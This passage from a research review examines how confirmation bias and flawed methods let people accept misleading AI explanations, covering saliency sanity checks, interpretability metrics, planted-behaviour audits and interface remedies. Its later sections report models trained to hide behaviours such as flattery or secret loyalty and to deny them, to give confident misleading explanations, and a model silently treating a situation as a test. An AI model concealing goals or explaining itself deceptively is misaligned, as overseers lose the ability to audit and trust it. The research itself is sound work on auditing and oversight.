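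Participants who saw poor explanations rarely concluded that there was nothing to learn from them. In the 55% group, 33 people described a wrong pattern and only 13 described none. Poor explanations weren't the only cause of such errors, because 31 people with perfect explanations also described a wrong pattern. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their test scores only when the explanations were fully correct, so users with poor explanations couldn't rely on their own sense of quality as a warning.

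Baer and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which participants had no knowledge or intuition to rely on. This let them isolate the effect of explanation quality, but it also meant participants had no earlier belief for an explanation to confirm.

Three experiments compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. Morrison and colleagues found that wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Spitzer and colleagues found that wrong explanations of architectural styles harmed people's performance both with the AI system and alone afterwards, a lasting effect like the one in Bauer and colleagues' investment game. Cabitza and colleagues found similar harm with logic puzzles. All three comparisons measured how well people did the task with the AI system's help. They show that bad explanations harm performance, but not whether people are more easily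 misled by bad explanations that agree with what they already believe.

The main experiments differ in which parts of the link they can test:

| Experiment | Recorded earlier beliefs | Included a group without explanations | Varied the quality of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues, investment game | Only through decisions | Yes | No |
| Bauer and colleagues, property prices | Yes | Yes | No |
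| Kim and colleagues | No | No | Not in a controlled way |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Pesenti and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Baer and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

None of these experiments both recorded participants' earlier beliefs and varied explanation quality. A researcher could do both by repeating the property experiment with accurate SHAP values for some experts and altered ones for others, making sure that each kind sometimes agreed with an expert's belief and sometimes conflicted with it. If altered values that agreed with experts' beliefs influenced them as strongly as accurate ones did, while experts discounted conflicting values whether or not they were accurate, that would be direct evidence that people use agreement as a substitute for quality.

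## How developers and researchers accept misleading explanations

Users see only the explanations a developer has decided to show them. Before that, the developer has picked an explanation method, tried it on some examples and concluded that it works. Researchers follow much the same steps before they publish. Few experiments have tested whether confirmation bias affects these steps. Most of the evidence concerns where methods and metrics fail to rule out misleading explanations, rather than what the people using them believed.

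### From choosing a method to shipping it

Suppose a developer believes that her model detects collapsed lungs by the lung edge, when it may in fact detect chest drains. Confirmation bias could enter at every step, but each choice also has an ordinary explanation:

| Step | How confirmation bias could enter | Another reason for the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a method | She tries several and keeps the one whose heatmaps mark the lung edge | The method is popular or easy to install |
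| Look at a few examples | She opens the X-rays where she expects a match | She has no time to look at more |
| Keep those that make sense | She saves the matches and forgets the rest | Her slides need clear pictures |
| Explain the others | She looks for faults in the method only when a heatmap surprises her | Surprising results often do come from bugs |
| Ship or publish | She counts the saved examples as a test | She has a deadline, and nobody asks for a better test |

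Keeping only the sensible examples can badly mislead people. Suppose, using invented figures, that the method marks the lung edge in 90% of heatmaps if the model is sound and uses the lung edge, and in 60% if the model is flawed and uses drains. The developer looks at ten heatmaps and puts four that mark the lung edge on a slide. She would find at least four almost every time with the sound model, but also about 95% of the time with the flawed one. A colleague who was 70% sure the model was sound should now be 71% sure if he knows how she chose the four. If he assumes she picked them at random, he will be 92% sure. If she had told him that only six of the ten marked the lung edge, he should have dropped to about 9%.

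Explaining away the odd heatmaps can make this worse, because most methods have settings the developer can change, such as how many patches LIME cuts the image into. If she changes the settings whenever a heatmap looks wrong and stops when one looks right, she will nearly always get a match. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of a match, at least one of three attempts will match about 94% of the time, even for the model that detects drains.

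In *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI*, Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues (2023) write that what makes a good explanation is "largely subjective". They cite a study in which financial supervisors considered every kind of information about an AI system relevant, while banks considered only some of it relevant. A bank's developers may therefore accept an explanation that its supervisor would find incomplete, though that could reflect the bank's interests rather than bias.

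### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

In 2018, researchers often chose heatmap methods by how good the pictures looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), tested whether those pictures depended on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the layer nearest the output. At each stage, they made a new heatmap of the same photograph. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced.

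| Method | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients, Grad-CAM | The heatmap changed |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The heatmap stayed almost the same |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | The object remained visible, but the signs of the attributions changed |

Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network. It produced similar heatmaps for the trained network and for one with random weights, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that nobody could use it to debug a model.

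The last row of the table shows how looking at a heatmap can mislead. For example, a model might compute a weighted sum of four pixels for an image (0, 0, 1, 1), whose first two pixels are black background. The gradient × input method multiplies each pixel by its weight. With trained weights of (2, −1, 3, 1), the attributions are (0, 0, 3, 1). With random weights of (−1, 4, −2, 2), they are (0, 0, −2, 2). In both heatmaps the background is blank and the object is coloured, because a black pixel has a value of zero and its attribution is therefore zero whatever its weight. If the software shows the size of each attribution but not its sign, a viewer sees the same object in the same place in both.

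In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients still produced digit-shaped heatmaps, which the researchers thought an analyst could mistake for legitimate explanations.

The researchers also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. They warned that a person who reads the highlighted edges as an explanation "is at risk of confirmation bias". The study had no participants, so it didn't test this warning. It does show that some methods give a developer a picture that looks right to her whether or not the model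 has learned anything, so such a picture shouldn't make her more confident in what she already believes.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether these methods fail depends on the images. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps looked different from those it produced for a random network. A photograph of a single bird can't show this difference, because a method that follows the model and one that traces outlines will both highlight the bird. Guided Backpropagation therefore does respond to what a model has learned in some settings, but a developer whose images each show one object would still get little from it.

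*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original test and found that randomizing the model's weights changed the heatmaps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the old and new heatmaps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. This agrees with the original result for signed attributions, but it doesn't help a person who judges a heatmap by its outline.

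Researchers also sometimes infer too much when a method passes the test. The test can rule out a method that ignores the model, but it can't show that a method describes the model correctly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found that the heatmaps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a program that used the model's weights to generate random colours would also pass, because new weights would give new colours.

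### Data scientists and the tools they trust

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied whether two explanation tools helped data scientists find common problems in data and models. One tool was SHAP. The other builds a model simple enough for its charts to show how each feature affects the output. The researchers watched 11 data scientists use the tools and surveyed another 197. They concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

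This is good evidence that technical training doesn't protect people from over-reliance, but weaker evidence of confirmation bias. Someone who misreads a chart may be seeing what she expected, or she may not understand the chart. She may also trust a tool because other people use it, without having any view about the model.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues asked what practitioners do when two explanation methods contradict each other. They interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement and turned the answers into measures, including feature agreement and rank agreement. Suppose one method ranks the top features of an X-ray as drain, lung edge, rib, and another ranks them as lung edge, drain, heart. The lists have two of their three features in common, so their feature agreement is 2/3. No feature holds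 the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0.

Krishna and colleagues found frequent disagreement among six popular explanation methods on four datasets. They then showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The data scientists mostly used rules of thumb. Some preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and some chose the explanation that fitted their intuition better.

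Those reasons point to different causes. A data scientist who always sides with SHAP is following habit or SHAP's reputation. One who sides with whichever of SHAP and LIME agrees with him is using his belief to choose the evidence for it. That may be reasonable distrust of the other explanation, as long as he doesn't then count the one he chose as new support for his belief.

### Good scores for random language models

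Researchers who study the internals of language models have run into the same problem. Inside a language model, each word or part of a word becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which changes from layer to layer. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to one recognizable thing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

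x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the original list, each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each z is how much of that direction is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately with few non-zero values of z. Researchers call each entry in the longer list a latent, and hope each latent matches one concept, such as legal language.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe, so researchers have a language model describe them. The model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description, then uses the description to predict which of a set of other passages activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the automated interpretability score as the share of those predictions that are correct.

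Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the randomization test on this score in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they also replaced each word with fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so that the numbers held no information about the text. They then scored a random sample of 100 latents from each autoencoder.

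The control scored close to chance. In the larger models, copies with random weights scored nearly as well as the trained ones, even though they had learned nothing about language. The gap was wider in the small models, and earlier research on one-layer models and on chess games also found clear differences between trained and random networks. The score therefore fails to distinguish trained networks from random ones in many settings, but not all.

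The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore produce a latent that responds to a single word. Such a latent is very easy to describe, so it gets a high score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in the random models. The researchers stress that sparse autoencoders may well find real concepts in trained models, but that a high average score isn't enough to show it.

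In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and weakened the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, so they could check how many the autoencoders found. In the more realistic of two versions, some directions appeared much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which would usually pass for a good result. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth found 43%.

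They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values, and compared them with fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single latents match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely latents can edit the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

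The "random" autoencoders in these results were only partly random, because every version could still learn with its remaining parts. In the loosest version, the directions could also move away from their random starting points, as long as their cosine similarity to those points stayed at 0.8 or more. In the smaller of the two language models, which has 2,304 activations per word, a direction can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 to some meaningful direction, whereas two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An autoencoder like this may have learned a good deal, so its high scores don't prove that the measures reward randomness.

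*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) helps locate the weakness by damaging an autoencoder in two ways. Shuffling its directions, so that each latent pointed to the wrong one, barely changed the automated interpretability score, because the score depends only on when a latent is active. Replacing the autoencoder with a random one made the score fall sharply. Researchers can therefore use the score to detect a useless autoencoder, but not to tell whether the directions are right or, given the results of Heap and colleagues, whether the language model has learned anything.

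Researchers still rely on the score. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 0.866 for a new kind of language model, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width, and justifies the score by its close agreement with human assessments. That agreement doesn't answer the objection, since people would also find a latent that responds to a single word easy to interpret. The comparison shows that the new model's neurons are easier to describe, but not that the descriptions capture the model's computation.

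None of these experiments recorded what researchers expected to find. A team that believes its autoencoder has found real concepts could accept a high score because it fits that belief. The team could equally have chosen the score because it is easy to compute and commonly reported.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with methods that were standard at the time. Areas of the salmon's brain seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on noise give about 50 positive results.

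*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internals of AI systems produces false positives like the apparent brain activity once found in a dead salmon. To demonstrate this, the researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found statistically significant correlations between its internal activity and whether a review was positive. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they describe this as the easy case because the correction would remove the effect.

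The researchers also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the random BERT network's activity whether a review was positive, and it did better than chance. This is probably because a random network preserves information about which words it received. The probe can learn to associate "awful" with bad reviews, even though nothing in BERT represents what the review means. A researcher who expected to find a representation of sentiment could easily report finding one.

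Researchers can guard against misleading explanations by comparing the result with randomized copies of the network. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 randomized copies, the p-value is 1/21, just under 5%. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well. Networks often have more than one pathway that is sufficient to produce an output. A researcher who looks for one of these pathways will find it and may stop there, and a colleague who expected a different one could find that one too.

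This allows a lot of confirmation bias, but the paper attributes the failures to statistics rather than psychology. It is a position paper and takes most of its examples from other teams' work. It discusses the opposing view that each failure is specific to one method and that better methods will fix it. It replies that many of the fixes proposed so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, which is fair as long as nobody later presents the exploration as a test.

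### Turning internal activity into text

Some laboratories have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described such a shift at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team would concentrate on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gave is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why a model misbehaved, and the answer often depends on what was happening inside the model at the time.

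*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that explains a model's activations in sentences instead of scores. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first writes a description of activations from the model under study, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate rebuild.

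The method has an advantage over asking a model to explain itself, because a description unrelated to the activations won't help to rebuild them. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. A description could contain enough information to rebuild the activations well and still include a sentence that misleads a human reader. They report that the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without saying so. The researchers checked their case studies with independent methods rather than relying only on how convincing the text sounded.

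A related tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the original version averaged over many positions in a text, some of which added a lot of noise. Their new version groups similar activations, learns to give little weight to groups that produce poor results, and filters out spurious words. They found that it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Filtering out noise is sensible, and learned weights leave less room for personal judgement than choosing by hand. Someone who removed words because they looked wrong would again be keeping only the examples that make sense.

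Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. When such monitoring produces text, a fluent description can still be wrong, so the text is best used to raise suspicions that someone then checks in another way, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. Checking is especially important in investigations, because an investigator who already suspects that a model knowingly broke a rule may be persuaded much more by a fluent sentence that supports the suspicion than by a blurred heatmap. Only experiments on investigators can show whether they question the sentences they expected, since tests of the tool measure only how often its sentences are wrong.

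### When one model writes the explanation and another grades it

Companies also use language models to grade explanations written for ordinary users. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, studied this for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. In their setup, the model first chooses an answer and then writes an explanation for it. Other models help to calculate three scores from 0 to 1:

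- Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms.
- Contrastiveness is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives, after software has hidden the answers in the text.
- Concept attribution is the share of relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.

All three scores measure whether the explanation fits the image and the answer, not whether it is faithful to how the model chose that answer. Because the model wrote the explanation after choosing the answer, a persuasive justification can score well even if it doesn't reflect what produced the choice.

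The scores can also mislead developers about whether an answer is right. In one example, the model wrongly answered that two solutions had equal concentrations of green particles, yet its explanation scored 0.75 for visual fidelity and a perfect 1 for contrastiveness. In another, the model answered that a cow and a sheep had a symbiotic relationship, when the right answer was that they competed. The explanation got full marks for concept attribution, though mentioning both animals doesn't show how they relate. Its support score was 0.915 for the wrong answer and 0.995 for the right one, giving a contrastiveness of 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995), or 0.479. A developer who saw only 0.479 couldn't tell that the explanation supported both answers.

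Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate explanations. Three had never evaluated explanations directly and drew on similar work, such as judging translations or summaries. All nine said automated scoring was becoming popular. The five who worked at large technology companies said it was almost always the default, because human ratings take too long. One professor collected human ratings for a small part of the data and compared them with the automated scores.

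The participants found the scores hard to interpret and verify. One said that "the most important issue is making sense of the score". Another admitted that their team looked at only a sample of examples, and called this "not very satisfactory". A third said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it."

The researchers then built an interface that lets people filter explanations by their scores and see how each score came about. Sixteen people used it for ten minutes and a spreadsheet-like version for another ten. They flagged an average of 2.44 examples as problematic with the new interface and 1.69 with the other (p = 0.04). The researchers did not check whether the flagged examples had problems, so some of the increase may be false alarms. Participants also felt they understood the scores better with the new interface, but their trust in the scores did not differ significantly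 between the two. Several participants found faults in the scores themselves. For instance, hiding the answers in an explanation about the colour of a shirt left almost nothing to grade.

### What counts as direct evidence

The participant who trusts scores that match their own judgement comes close to describing confirmation bias. But comparing a score with human judgement, as the professor who collected human ratings did, can be a sound way to validate it. If people write down their judgements before they see the scores, on examples chosen in advance, disagreements count against the score as much as agreements count for it. But if someone sees the score first and then asks whether it seems right, the score can influence the judgement that is supposed to check it.

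Similar direct evidence comes from the data scientists who chose the explanation that fitted their intuition, the five surveyed practitioners who assumed their explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and the research team that noticed its own preference for heatmaps it agreed with. In each case people said that agreement had influenced them, which popularity and haste can't explain. But the groups are small, and nobody established whether the habit led these people to accept a misleading explanation. Kaur and colleagues observed people making mistakes, but over-reliance or confusion could account for those mistakes. The experiments on random networks show that misleading explanations exist, but they had no participants, so they couldn't test whether people's beliefs lead them to accept such explanations.

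An experiment could separate haste, trust in a popular method, and confirmation bias by measuring how carefully developers check heatmaps. A researcher could build models known to use either the lung edge or the drain, ask developers which they expect, and record how long they spend checking each heatmap. Developers in a hurry should check every heatmap briefly. Those who trust a popular method should accept surprising heatmaps as readily as expected ones. Biased developers should check the surprising heatmaps and accept the expected ones. Since it is reasonable to check a surprising result more carefully, the researcher would also have to tell developers how often the method errs in each direction, and see whether they still accept more wrong heatmaps when these match their expectations.

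## Tests, interface designs and standards proposed as remedies

Nobody knows how often most explanation methods misdescribe a model. The most direct remedy is to measure this on models whose workings the researcher already knows. Other proposals allow for the possibility that explanations may be wrong, and would change how researchers test people, what users see on screen or what regulators require.

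### Tests with a known answer

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of "known answer": the features that truly relate to the outcome and the features the model uses, which may be the wrong ones. It judges explanations by the features the model uses, with artificial data from which software can remove a feature without creating an unnatural input.

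The choice matters even for a sound model. Suppose the brightness at the lung edge is the sum of a sign of disease (3) and the exposure of the X-ray (2), while the brightness in an empty corner depends only on exposure (2). The corner alone carries no information about the disease, but a model that subtracts the corner from the edge gets 5 − 2 = 3, the sign of disease. Statisticians call a feature like the corner a suppressor variable. A heatmap that highlights the corner accurately reflects the model, though a radiologist may take the highlight for a fault.

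*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) treats credit for suppressors as an error, while a test based on what the model uses would treat it as correct. Two research teams can therefore agree on the facts but disagree on whether the same heatmap is right. The paper also notes that many planted tests leave out realistic correlations between an object and its background, so a method may pass them and still highlight the background in hospital images. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a similar problem with watermarks. Feature attributions alone can't show whether a model uses a watermark as a shortcut or whether the watermark is only a nuisance that makes the model less accurate.

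With language models, researchers create a known answer by training a specific behaviour into the model. They call the result a model organism, after the animals biologists study in place of harder cases. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation that named only irrelevant facts, and a third were not trained to explain themselves.

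An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted the rest, with or without one extra source of information:

| Extra information | Untrained in explaining | Truthful models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

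Relevance patching estimates how strongly each fact affects the model's decision. It helped whether or not the model was truthful, and so did a simpler method based on gradients. No other tool for reading the model's internals reliably helped. The gains were modest and shrank for the hardest rules, where even relevance patching reached only 60.8%, compared with 57.2% without it.

Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in the scores each tool gave the facts. For relevance patching, about 56% of the variation in scores depended on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. For another tool, the logit lens, about 2% depended on this, while 47% depended on which fact it was. The logit lens would tend to give the car's colour a similar score whether or not the model used colour, much as some heatmaps stayed the same after Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights.

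In a harder test, the investigator has to discover the planted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using conversation alone, and 58.0% with a tool that fed the model many varied text openings and collected its continuations.

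Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped mainly with the easiest group of models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence on its own and still not help the agent, because the agent used it too little, couldn't separate signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A developer could have the same difficulties with a tool that passed every accuracy test.

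### Do planted cases resemble natural ones?

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one picked up in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found traces of the planted behaviour even when the models were processing unrelated text. It describes these traces as artificially strong and recommends mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training.

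Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. They gave each small language model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military topics came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

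One tool they tested, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in copies that had learned it just by imitating those models' outputs. The rate fell to 10.8% when the researchers added the quirk during a stage of the model's original training, which is probably closest to how natural faults arise. Mixing in unrelated material had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about as easy in four.

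These models had only about a billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to large ones, but the spread is still too wide to ignore. If a tool finds 41% of planted behaviours, that score depends on both the tool and how the behaviours were planted. Planting can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two models that each showed the cake quirk in 71% of cases. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself.

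In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched ordinary conversations for odd behaviour instead of planting it, then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, a language model misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, claiming that a function returned values from 2 to 9 when it returned values from 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs had misled the model. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

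Experiments like this provide a known answer for natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or the tool that describes activations in sentences. None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for both of the models studied and for agents that ran on models from three different companies. Some of the researchers had helped develop two of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

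Their explanation is that a planted quirk shows up as something out of place. If a model's activations represent submarines while it is discussing the weather, an investigator has a strong clue. A natural cause, such as the word "max", is already visible in the prompt, so the investigator needs the link between the word and the mistake. The tools almost never supplied it. When the edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions written in sentences stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

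This is the best evidence so far that success on planted cases may not carry over to other cases. However, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they could include only behaviour that an edit to the prompt would change. Investigators most need these tools where no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model acted differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The tools might do better in those cases, but that would be hard to check.

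Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which the sentence-writing tool had suggested why a model behaved as it did. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A guess is not evidence, so the tool may still have been useful. But an investigator may find the tool's sentence convincing because it matches her own first guess.

### Predictions written down in advance

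A developer who can't build model organisms can still write down what she expects before she opens any heatmaps. In 2023, Giovanni Cinà and colleagues proposed a structured version of this in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*. The developer states what she thinks the explanations mean, then tests that interpretation against the data instead of judging a few heatmaps by eye.

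Picking images at random and setting the pass mark in advance can make a test much better at telling a sound model from a flawed one. In the earlier invented example, a method marked the lung edge in 90% of heatmaps for a sound model and 60% for a flawed one. A developer who wanted four good pictures out of ten could nearly always find them with either model. If she instead picks 20 X-rays at random and commits to trusting the model only if at least 16 heatmaps mark the lung edge, a sound model passes about 96% of the time and a flawed one about 5%.

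She could set that threshold only because the example supplies the two rates. In practice, she would have to estimate them from planted models, which raises the doubts just described. Without the rates, she can still choose X-rays for which her belief and its rival predict different heatmaps, such as those of patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. Writing down her prediction first stops her from reinterpreting a failure afterwards, but it can't reveal whether the heatmaps are inaccurate in a way that happens to support her belief.

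### Scoring what people can do with an explanation

An accurate explanation may still be useless to its reader. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, a patient or a healthcare organization to understand and do. Researchers can test whether an explanation succeeds by giving its readers tasks that have right answers, such as predicting the model's output or detecting its errors.

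People's own reports are a poor substitute for such tasks. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues in which clinicians' ratings of how useful explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them.

People can score well on a prediction task without using the explanation. If a model is right 80% of the time, a radiologist who ignores the heatmaps and diagnoses every patient correctly will predict 80% of its outputs. Researchers should therefore report results separately for the cases where the model is wrong, which are the most informative, and include a group that sees no explanations. Explanations can also give the output away. If software drew a red border around every flagged X-ray, everyone would predict the flags perfectly and learn nothing about the reasons for them. A developer who trained explanations to raise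 prediction scores might produce a subtler version of the red border, and the scores would become another proxy made unreliable by being used as a target.

The score also depends on who makes the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain their own behaviour, then had other models use the explanations to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled strong ones. AI agents make such tests cheap to run, but they are poor substitutes for developers who have long hoped that their model works.

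Testing whether people catch a model's errors comes closer to measuring what a hospital wants from an explanation. In Kim and colleagues' four-option task with birds, people could often identify a model's prediction without noticing that it was wrong. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a 2020 talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, describes a study that compared a model with a visible formula to one that gave no reasons. People caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the formula, which seriously challenges the assumption that transparency makes people vigilant. Confirmation bias may have had little to do with this result, though, because the extra numbers could have distracted people from the odd case in front of them.

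Such tests are expensive because good models make few errors, so a realistic test needs many experts to collect enough judgements of wrong outputs. In one design for a medical study, from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, experts judge 20 images, of which the model gets three wrong. Suppose experts catch half of the errors without explanations, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. She would need about 384 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. Since each expert sees only three, that means about 130 experts per group, and more if some experts are much better than others.

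### Interfaces that invite disagreement

Most systems give an answer and then explain it, which leaves the user to accept or reject the answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed an alternative he calls evaluative AI, in which the system need not recommend anything. The user picks a possible answer, such as "collapsed lung", and the system presents evidence for and against it, then does the same for any other answer the user wants to consider.

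Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when they saw evidence on both sides than when they saw a recommendation and its explanation. They were also slightly more likely to go against the AI when it was right.

The design has two weaknesses if the user already holds a belief. First, she chooses which answers to examine, so she can examine only her own, as people did with Wason's number rule. Second, she may still read evidence on both sides in a biased way, as the death penalty experiment showed, and if nobody knows how faithful the evidence is, she can more easily dismiss the side she dislikes. An interface that automatically showed evidence on the leading alternative would address the first weakness but not the second.

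In a simpler design, users give their own judgement before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think* alongside other ways of making people think before they accept advice. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its interface by satisfaction survey would probably reject them.

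It is much less clear whether judging first also reduces confirmation bias. It protects a doctor from simply adopting the AI's answer, but it also gives her an answer of her own to defend. Rosbach and colleagues studied pathologists who had judged first, and they still seemed to rely on the AI more when it roughly agreed with them. The design also helps researchers because it records the earlier belief, which any study of confirmation bias needs.

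Ha and Kim tested remedies for confirmation bias directly. They combined four debiasing strategies with three types of explanation and gave each participant one of the twelve combinations. The strategies either added information or changed how the interface delivered it. The researchers recorded participants' behavior and opinions of the system, and took account of how long they looked at it.

In one experiment, giving people information in advance reduced the bias, which is encouraging because it is easy to do. Explanations in words produced more trust than visual ones and were particularly helpful to people who decided quickly. That higher trust is less encouraging, since a hurried reader may trust a fluent sentence whether or not it is accurate. The experiment compared ways of presenting explanations, so it can't show whether advance information made people better at telling faithful explanations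 from unfaithful ones.

The most useful information to give in advance would be the method's error rate. The screen could show the doctor that this kind of heatmap marks the lung edge in 60% of cases even when the model ignores it. To estimate that figure, a researcher would need to test many deliberately flawed models, because a hundred heatmaps from one model are evidence about only that model. If she built 20 flawed models, opened one heatmap from each and found that 12 marked the lung edge, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If the method also marks the lung edge 90% of the time for sound models, a doctor who was 70% sure that the model was sound should be between 72% and 85% sure after seeing the lung edge marked. Even a range this wide would be better than assuming that the method is nearly always right.

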